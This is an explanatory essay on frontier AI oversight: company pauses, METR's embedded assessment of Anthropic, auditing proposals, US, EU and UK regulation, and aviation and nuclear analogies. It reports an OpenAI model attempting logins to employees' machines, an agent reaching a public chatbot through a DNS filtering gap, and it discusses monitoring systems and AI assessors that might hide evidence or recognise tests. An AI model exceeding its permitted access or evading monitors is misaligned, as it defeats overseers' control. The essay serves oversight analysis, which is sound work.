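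On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety, and that OpenAI had committed in its Preparedness Framework to pause once a model reached the "Critical" threshold. The largest planned training run stayed on hold while OpenAI gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller ones. OpenAI also delayed many tasks involving Astra until it could move them to more secure systems.

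OpenAI was quite open about the safeguards it had added. Before August, its monitoring had not covered every training run and test in which models used tools. Now it would cover all of them for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This monitoring would use roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covered. OpenAI also described network controls designed so that a single compromise would not be enough to reach the internet. But it published no test results for these safeguards, so readers learned very little about how well they worked.

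They had already faced the same difficulty in July, when OpenAI described how it had decided to redeploy an internal model that had pursued misaligned actions. The company replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with better monitoring. It reported that the monitoring caught "considerably more" of the bad actions and that every miss was of low severity. In one miss, the model had tried to log in to other OpenAI employees' machines without a good reason. The attempt failed, so "low severity" may be fair, but an outside assessor might have judged it more serious, given that the Hugging Face disclosure came the same month.

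On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web reached a public chatbot through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI stopped that run, then decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done more red-teaming. The company acknowledged that its safety case had assumed the model "could not access the live internet".

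The pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI had set the conditions for resuming, carried out the tests and decided that it had passed. On 23 October, Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported that the company would take the more drastic step of no longer letting frontier models access the internet during training.

OpenAI deserves credit for stopping when that was expensive, and for admitting that an assumption in its safety case was false. Its decisions to resume may all have been right, but the company gave outsiders little evidence to check them, and its previous assurance about network controls had lasted about a month.

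### Anthropic's decision not to pause

Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion about its own models that August. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company pointed to a 186-page risk report and argued that a pause was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held. Both companies were preparing to go public, so each had an interest in looking responsible and in not falling behind.

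Anthropic once promised to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities, but it withdrew its unilateral pause commitments in February 2026. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes this change as having "dialed back" the language. Pausing alone can let a careless rival take the lead, which is a reasonable argument for the change, but that was equally true when Anthropic made the promise. A commitment matters most when keeping it is inconvenient, and other people can't rely on one that its maker can withdraw at any time. OpenAI kept its promise to pause in August, but it too could have rewritten its policy first, and it announced at the same time that the framework would change.

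### What outside assessors would need

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts use confidential information to verify developers' claims about safety and security. The auditors would examine the whole company, including its internal deployments, protection against theft and decision-making. A model that passes every test can still be dangerous if anyone at the company can copy its weights.

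They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. Auditors have to see more for themselves when an audit is meant to provide more confidence.

| Level | What the auditors see and rely on | Feasibility in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly what the company tells them, about a particular system | The best existing practice, and a suitable starting point for all frontier developers |
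| AAL-2 | More confidential information and fewer of the company's own statements, covering the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems and processes, with fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out any deception by the company that would matter to the result | Not yet feasible |

Depending on the level, auditors might need a model's internals, details of its training, records of how the company allocates computing power, minutes of decisions and interviews with staff. If a company says it uses 20% of its computing power for monitoring, an AAL-1 auditor might see a spreadsheet with that figure. A higher-level auditor would want readings from the machines and some assurance that the company had included all its data centres.

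An audit can go out of date within days, so Brundage and colleagues want its conclusions to lapse automatically when an important assumption fails. They also want standard terms of engagement, to stop companies from shopping around. Suppose a model is dangerous, and each of five assessors independently has a 10% chance of missing the danger. A company that can hire all five and publish only the most favourable report has a

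$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%$$

chance of getting the approval it wants. It's worth knowing that some of the paper's many authors work for METR and Apollo Research, which would be likely to carry out such audits, though this doesn't make the proposals wrong.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks calls for auditing put "the cart before the horse". An accountant can check a company's profits because accountants agree on what profit is. But AI developers seldom make standardised safety claims that can be cleanly verified, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Cotra wants developers to publish their evidence so that more people can argue about what it means. Brundage and colleagues had already argued that publication can't be enough, because many of the important details are legitimately secret. Each position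 is probably right for some kinds of evidence. A developer could publish how often its monitoring missed an attack without revealing how to train the model, and it could show the training method to auditors in private. But if experts don't agree on what the private evidence means, an auditor's verdict will mostly depend on which experts the company gave access to.

### Assessors inside the company, and rivals as testers

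An embedded assessor is an outsider who works within the developer and can see nearly as much as an employee. Dario Amodei called for such assessors at every frontier company in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and committed Anthropic to accepting them whatever its rivals did. He wants them to report incidents, help assess training processes as well as finished models, and verify that companies keep their safety commitments (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The Centre for the Governance of AI published a paper on the idea, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, the same month.

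An assessor embedded with a developer might be in the room when an engineer first notices a strange entry in the logs, while an auditor who visits once a year reads a finished account of what went wrong. Seeing problems early matters because the technology changes every few weeks. But an assessor who spends every day with the engineers may come to see things as they do.

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence and shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate, but it still chooses its evaluators itself.

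Elon Musk, who founded the AI developer xAI, has proposed that rival companies test each other's models. Rivals would have the competence that outsiders often lack and no wish to flatter, but they would also have reasons to exaggerate a competitor's faults and copy its good ideas. Two rivals that expected to test each other every year might instead agree to be lenient, perhaps without discussing it. Testing by rivals would therefore work best for faults that anyone can confirm, such as a method that reliably makes a model help with a cyberattack. It would work much less well for judging whether a model is safe overall, because a neutral party couldn't easily tell an honest objection from a commercially motivated one.

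### What METR found at Anthropic

METR had been assessing Anthropic for some time before the October announcement. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and METR thought the sample size, questions and framing made the results weak evidence about the overall level of risk. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought.

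In the more thorough November assessment, METR sought to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Such a speedup is a first sign of the self-improvement loop that Amodei wants the law to limit. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed Anthropic's staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

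METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was an index combining scores from many tests, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure was only 1.4, perhaps because earlier figures had understated how good Anthropic's models were, or because those models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

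METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, if Anthropic now makes 2 years of progress in a year, AI is responsible for 0.8 of the extra year, and the company would have made 1.2 years of progress without AI.

Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the information could accelerate other AI developers. That is a good safety reason, but a company protecting its commercial lead would say the same. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and it secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, so the public knows how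 much is missing. But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and a second opinion would be most valuable in such cases.

Brundage and colleagues suggest a partial solution: publish a redacted report and give the full one to the board and, in some cases, a regulator. The regulator could then at least judge whether the redactions were justified.

METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public and private statements. Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In the public version of its August risk report, the company described a considerable speed-up in its research from AI, but one still below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but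 considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators pointed to a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration, so Anthropic could accept that it had met the threshold without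 accepting that its August report had been wrong.

The episode is good evidence for giving assessors close access, because somebody who had seen only the public report could not have known that the private one was less certain. The episode also shows the limits of an assessor's power, since METR could criticise the August report only after Anthropic had used it to argue against a pause.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

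An outside assessor depends on employees who are willing to talk. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

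All three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what OpenAI had said about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

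These public statements aren't enough to settle the dispute. OpenAI's position isn't unreasonable in principle, because a company that shows secrets to outsiders has to control which secrets they see, and it would soon stop sharing any if each employee made that decision alone. But the researchers' fear could be justified even if OpenAI is right about the facts. An engineer who sees three colleagues lose their jobs after a dispute that involved METR may answer METR's next question as briefly as possible, and METR won't know what the engineer left out.

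Companies could reduce this problem by agreeing in writing, in advance, what employees may tell an assessor, and by letting the assessor interview them without their managers present. Brundage and colleagues also call for safe harbours, which would protect people who do safety research and auditing in good faith.

### Assessors' money, numbers and friendships

Gyges argues that METR is not a meaningful check on Anthropic because it is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic couldn't take away.

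Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have a conflict of interest. Gyges thinks that by this standard METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

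METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, which avoids the most obvious financial conflict of interest. It did accept free tokens, meaning free use of AI models. METR says on its website that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also provided access and tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. METR can't do much of its work without access to frontier models, so a company could hurt it by withdrawing that access, even if the company had never paid it.

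METR's record is the best reply to the charge that it is too close to Anthropic. It told the public that one Anthropic risk report didn't support its conclusion and that the next was unhelpfully worded on an important point. It also announced that Anthropic had removed most of its best evidence. An organisation that wanted only to please Anthropic would hardly have published this. Gyges, too, credits METR with professionalism and candour. But METR has not yet faced a case in which its criticism would cost Anthropic billions of dollars, so its record is less reassuring about what it would do then.

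Strict rules on personal ties would also exclude many of the people who know enough to do the work. Brundage and colleagues propose milder rules, such as compulsory disclosure of financial relationships and a waiting period before anyone moves between a developer and an auditor. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of American public companies. These measures would address conflicts of interest over money and careers better than those arising from friendship, which is common in a small field where many people have known each other for years.

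The objection about staff numbers depends partly on how much work is involved. Two and a half people produced a useful estimate of one quantity in eleven weeks. They couldn't also have watched every training run, checked the security of the weights and read the alarms each night, which is closer to what Amodei's proposal would require.

METR's record does not resolve the point about authority. Amodei compares embedded assessors to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but a bank can't tell its supervisor to leave. METR describes its purpose as informing the public, which doesn't require the power to stop a release. Gyges's criticism is therefore strongest against anyone who treats METR's presence as a substitute for a body that can block a release, but it is not a reason to prefer having no embedded assessors.

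### Letting AI systems do part of the judging

AI systems already do some of this work. In the monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August, small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning and decide whether to alert people. No human team could read that much. If OpenAI's agents carried out a million tasks a day and the system raised a false alarm on one in 10,000, staff would still have 100 false alarms to examine each day, which would take 50 hours at half an hour each.

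An AI assessor might also ease the conflict between giving assessors access and keeping a company's information secret. Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarise or analyse information that is too sensitive for a company to show auditors directly. A model on a sealed computer could read the evidence Anthropic redacted and report only whether it supported METR's conclusion. The model's memory of everything else could then be erased, whereas a human assessor who had signed a confidentiality agreement would still remember the evidence.

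Independence is harder to arrange. METR mostly used its free tokens for data analysis, so it was presumably relying on Anthropic's models to help assess Anthropic. That is harmless if people check the calculations. It would be much riskier to let a model decide which documents people read, because a model with a hidden motive could leave out the worst ones. Using a competitor's model would help, though models trained on similar data may miss the same problems. Someone could test an AI assessor by planting faults in a set of safety cases and counting how many it finds. An assessor that found 95 out of 100 would probably be good at spotting the kinds of faults people know how to plant, but it might miss other kinds.

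How much authority to give an AI judge depends on the mistakes it could make. If it can only pause a training run, its errors waste computing power and inconvenience engineers, but people can correct them the next day. OpenAI already plans for runs to pause automatically if nobody responds to a serious alarm in time. An AI judge that could also approve restarts might let an unsafe run continue, which could cause irreversible harm.

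Barrett and colleagues question the hope that AI will solve AI safety unless people also come to understand the solution. An executive who approves a dangerous system because an AI model recommended it has taken responsibility for a judgement that perhaps nobody in the company can explain. Barrett and colleagues' test would expose this quickly, because the executive couldn't say why the recommendation was right or what would make it wrong. They add that discovering people can't understand a highly advanced AI may itself be useful. It would give someone deciding whether to switch one on a good reason to wait.

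## Governments and standards bodies as judges

METR can criticise Anthropic's evidence but can't stop Anthropic from releasing a model. A government could stop a release if the law gave it four powers.

A city council can hold four different powers over restaurants. It sets a standard when it requires kitchens to keep meat below 5°C, and its inspectors verify compliance by checking the fridge temperature. If nobody may open a restaurant without a permit, the council has a licensing power, and if it can close a kitchen that is already serving, it can withdraw permission. A council that has only inspectors may find that a restaurant's chicken is too warm, but it cannot stop the owner from serving it.

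Licensing and withdrawal both let officials say no, but they put the burden of proof on different parties. A restaurant owner who needs a permit has to satisfy the council before serving anyone, while one who doesn't can serve until the council finds a problem, by which time some customers may be ill.

### American oversight by invitation

On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It told officials to build a classified benchmark of how good AI models are at cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic intelligence agency, decides when a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the developers and the government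 choose together.

All of this is voluntary, and the 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer two days. The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was good at designing biological viruses or resisting shutdown wouldn't be covered unless it was also good at hacking. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, so it wouldn't stop a developer from releasing a model the day after the NSA director concluded that it could break into every bank in the country.

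Officials had 60 days to design the voluntary framework. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reports that they met the 1 August deadline, but that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The government also needed companies' consent to see their models. Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026) reports that in June it was still urging Meta to submit its models for review, as OpenAI and Google already did.

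At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists its four layers as controls on models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The White House announced no way to enforce any of them. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Trump called the agreement "morally binding", praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and continued to oppose federal legislation. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but they would mostly act after the harm had occurred.

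In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the commitment as a path towards self-regulation but notes that it leaves questions unanswered. A joint promise has one advantage over six separate ones, because each company has less reason to fear that its caution will only help its rivals. But that advantage depends on the companies being able to tell who is keeping the promise. In February, Anthropic dropped its own commitment to pause, and nothing in the announcement would prevent a signatory from dropping this one.

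### The FRONTIER Act

A bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would create some of the missing powers. It covers developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations and gives larger developers more duties. A "large" developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to write and publish a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements. It would also have to hire an outside auditor every year to check that it was following the framework. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay couldn't depend on the result. The auditor would see unredacted records, although the developer could forbid copying or even note-taking.

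A second kind of outsider, an independent verification organisation, would judge the quality of the framework, which this audit would not cover. "Very large" developers, meaning companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire one. The verifier would judge whether the company's whole approach to catastrophic risk was adequate, including its internal use of models, and report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months. Models would not be licensed, but an Under Secretary of Commerce would license the verifiers and could revoke the licence of one that had approved inadequate safeguards.

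Some of these rules would have helped with METR's work at Anthropic, such as those letting the government read a verifier's full report and rule on whether the company had redacted too much of the public version. The penalties are weaker. A developer that ignored its verifier's right of access would face a fine of up to $1 million a day, which is at most about 11% of the $9 million or more that a top-tier company spends on AI each day.

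The bill defines adequate mitigation as enough to make a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a release would bring society $40 billion but might cause a $10 trillion catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.3%, the expected loss is

$$0.003 \times \$10\text{ trillion} = \$30\text{ billion}$$

and the release passes. A company that made four such releases a year would pass every time, while running about a 1.2% annual risk of catastrophe. Britain's HSE puts a ceiling on the risk to any one person whatever the benefits, but the bill's definition has no ceiling.

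The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verifier that found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

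So the burden of proof would fall on the government, not the developer. This matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. If a model behaved well in tests but probably recognised that it was being tested, neither the developer nor the Secretary could show whether it is safe, and the bill would let the developer carry on.

OpenAI supports parts of the bill. *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (CBS News, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor the bill, H.R. 9925. The House referred it to two committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action by early September. None of the bill's powers exists yet, with Trump against legislation and Congress at what Duball calls an impasse.

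California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, follow them and report serious incidents. They must also disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. The state now wants to make audits mandatory, though its lawmakers are "still learning about the pitfalls", according to LAist's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would prohibit states from imposing new duties of this kind. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the bill's lead sponsor, presents this as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The bill would spare companies some duplicated work, but it would also leave the country with one judge of catastrophic risk, so if the Under Secretary's rules were lax, California couldn't make up for them.

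### Europe's power to withdraw a model

The European Union has gone furthest in turning such duties into law. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of the American bill's threshold. The developer must test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

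A voluntary Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, sets out one way to comply. OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework in May to explain how its practices fit the Code and California's law, while Meta declined to sign. Signatories promise to have qualified outsiders of their choosing evaluate their models before release, with two main exceptions. A developer can skip this step if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it has searched early and properly for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is understandable while few people can do the work, but it means a shortage of evaluators leads to fewer checks rather than fewer releases.

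The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

So the Commission can say no to a model, but normally only after its release. A signatory sends the Commission a report on its model at about the time it puts the model on the market, and doesn't have to wait for an answer. The Act also mainly covers models on the European market. A company in California could probably use a new model solely for its own research without the Commission's involvement, even though an agent might first escape from a sandbox during that research.

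### British advice without powers

Britain has a strong body for verifying AI safety but no AI regulator. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* set out the safeguards the institute considers most urgent, and said the institute was "not seeking to mandate requirements". The institute hopes companies will help develop good practice that could later inform formal standards.

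Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, but they consider it highly effective. It has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, and ten other countries have set up similar bodies. Companies may cooperate partly because the institute can't punish them for what it finds. If it became a regulator, their lawyers might start reviewing every answer they gave it.

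The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thinks voluntary cooperation isn't enough. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any right to see models and any power to halt their deployment. The committee points out that cooperation doesn't guarantee action when the government and a company disagree about a model's safety. A judge matters most in such disagreements, and at present the company prevails. The committee also notes that most of the leading developers are based in the United States and China. Parliament couldn't stop an American company from training a model in the United States, though it could keep that model out of British hospitals.

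On 4 December, LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that, after a meeting with King Charles, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had pledged to follow ten principles of responsible development.

None of the American, European or British schemes would license a model before its release.

| Scheme | Who sets the standard | Who verifies | Who can stop a model |
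|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | The NSA director, for cyber capabilities | The government, if the developer agrees | Nobody, under the order |
| Joint Commitment | The companies, within four broad layers | Auditors and a committee of the company's board | The company |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | An Under Secretary of Commerce sets minimum rules, and developers write the frameworks | Auditors and licensed verifiers | The Secretary of Commerce, if catastrophe is imminent |
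| California's SB 53 | Developers, within the law's outline | No outside audit required | Nobody, though the state can seek fines |
| EU AI Act | EU law, with a voluntary Code | Developers, evaluators they choose, and the Commission | The Commission, normally after release |
| UK AI Security Institute | Nobody, beyond advice | The institute, if the developer agrees | Nobody |

### What the regulator didn't know about the 737 MAX

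Regulators seldom have enough staff to check everything, so they delegate some of the checking. Delegation failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX. One crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a false reading from a single sensor caused a program called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

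American law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to check, on the agency's behalf, that a design meets the rules. Boeing paid and managed the employees who did this for the 737 MAX. The FAA kept more of the work at the start, but had handed most of it to them by the time it certified the aircraft in March 2017.

The FAA's rule against catastrophic single failures should have prevented MCAS from relying on one sensor. But Boeing had classed an MCAS failure as less than catastrophic because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem and react within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react and found the result "catastrophic". A House of Representatives investigation found that several employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about this test, and that nobody told the FAA.

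Boeing also made MCAS more powerful during development. The program was originally meant only for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, but Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the stabiliser, the part of the tail that tilts the aircraft up or down, by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. The FAA officials responsible for pilot training didn't learn about the low-speed extension, and agreed to leave MCAS out of the manuals. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those officials, although a jury later acquitted the only one to stand trial. An international panel of aviation authorities found that Boeing's documents never presented MCAS to the FAA as one complete system, so different officials saw different pieces of it.

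Delegation alone doesn't explain all this. The FAA had delegated work for decades, and American airlines went from February 2009 to April 2018 without an accident that killed a passenger. The FAA also made a serious mistake of its own after the first crash. Its analysts estimated that the fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS, but the agency sent pilots a warning and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. After the second crash, China and the European Union both grounded the 737 MAX before the United States did, which is a good reason to have more than one judge.

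The FAA grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months. MCAS now compares two sensors and pushes the nose down only once each time it activates. A law that Congress passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and changes to them. The FAA must approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf, and can't delegate decisions about new critical features until it has examined the assumptions behind them. Managers who pressure those employees face penalties. These reforms dealt with design and didn't prevent the accident of January 2024, when a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not put back four bolts.

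A frontier developer could easily repeat the mistake made with MCAS. Suppose a company tells a verifier in March that its coding agent can edit only test files, and in June an engineer gives the agent access to live systems to save time. The verifier approved the agent without that access, just as the FAA based its training decision on an earlier version of MCAS. The FRONTIER Act partly deals with this by requiring verifiers to report within seven days of determining that their earlier conclusions no longer hold. But verifiers must first find out about the change, and under the bill that depends largely on the access they get.

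### A regulator that examines the evidence itself

A company that wants to build a nuclear reactor in the US sends its safety analysis to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC's engineers question the analysis and run their own calculations to check important results. The company can't start building until the NRC is satisfied. Once the reactor is running, NRC inspectors work at the plant full time.

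In January 2022 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rejected an application from the start-up Oklo to build a small reactor in Idaho, because Oklo had not supplied enough information about possible accidents and the equipment that would deal with them. Oklo was free to apply again. The NRC didn't have to show that the reactor was dangerous, whereas the Secretary of Commerce would have to show danger under the FRONTIER Act.

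Licensing by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the nearest existing model for the kind of declaration that OpenAI and the Future of Life Institute seem to want, but it is slow and expensive. The NRC took about three and a half years to review NuScale's small reactor, and the company spent over $500 million on its application. By contrast, DeepMind expected its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro to hold for four months. At the NRC's pace, a developer that finished a model every four months would have ten more waiting for review when it received a decision on the first.

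Engineers at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can calculate how hot a fuel rod will get if a pump fails, because the physics is well understood. A government that copied the NRC's procedures for AI would gain the right to refuse approval but not a comparable understanding of AI, so it might have to refuse the most capable models for years.

### Standards bodies and the choice of verifier

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry standards body as a middle way between self-policing and a government agency. It would be modelled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that American stockbroking firms pay for. FINRA writes rules for these firms, inspects them, and can fine or expel them.

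FINRA can enforce its rules because the law backs it. A firm that deals with the public generally has to belong, so expulsion puts it out of business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its punishments. An AI standards body that was also funded by industry but had voluntary membership would be much more like the Joint Commitment, since a developer that disliked a ruling could leave.

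A standards body can usually recruit specialists and revise its rules faster than a legislature, but it can miss problems outside its remit. FINRA and its predecessor regularly inspected Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm without uncovering one of the largest frauds in history, partly because Madoff ran it through an advisory business that they didn't regulate. An AI standards body that covered only released models could similarly miss problems with models deployed internally.

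The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, has a different plan for the problem of companies choosing their own assessors. Its *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, fund them from fees that developers opt to pay, and assign them to audits. Suppose eight of ten auditors would catch a certain fault 90% of the time and the other two only 30% of the time. A company that wants an easy audit picks one of those two, and has a 70% chance of getting away with the fault. If the clearinghouse assigns auditors at random, the chance of catching it is

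$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 78\%$$

and lenient auditors no longer win more business by being lenient. The weakness is the word "opt". A company with something to hide could decline to take part, so the clearinghouse would work best alongside a law like the FRONTIER Act that made audits compulsory.

The Federation of American Scientists' second plan concerns the executive order. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director decides both where the threshold lies and whether a model has reached it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The Federation wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to act as independent assessors, while the government would still make the final decision. A separate agency would publish the currently unknown criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

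It can be reasonable for one body to both write the rules and check whether applicants meet them, as the NRC does. The NRC publishes its rules and usually its reasons, so outsiders such as university physicists can point out errors. The NSA's benchmark is classified, which makes a separate assessor much more valuable. The research centres would have no financial stake in the developers' success, but they depend on the government for their income. That would make it easier for them to correct the NSA's calculations than to resist a president who wanted a particular answer.

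### Should a government have the last word?

The argument for state authority has five steps:

1. A frontier model could kill or injure people who have nothing to do with its developer and never agreed to the risk.
2. How much of that risk they should bear is a question of values, so the people who answer it should be accountable to them.
3. Whoever answers it must also be able to obtain the evidence and enforce a refusal.
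4. Only a government has both that accountability and that power.
5. So a government should have the last word on whether a developer may go ahead, even if others write the standards and do the testing.

The Commons committee similarly thinks decisions about the risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". The second and fourth steps have a gap, because a government is accountable only to its own citizens. People in Malawi can't vote out an American president who approves a dangerous model, but they have even less influence over a company's board. The gap is a reason to involve more governments, and it does little to strengthen the developer's claim to decide alone.

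A more practical objection is that governments don't understand the technology. Trump made this point when defending self-policing: "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models." It is hard, but UK AISI has been doing it for three years. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that it has attracted excellent technical staff despite paying less than the private sector. UK AISI argues that state evaluators have an advantage over private ones because they can use national security information in their tests. A government can also ask independent laboratories to examine the evidence and reserve for itself the decision about how much risk to accept. Even an expert regulator can fail, though. The FAA had decades of experience and plenty of engineers when it certified the 737 MAX, and it still didn't ask the right questions about MCAS.

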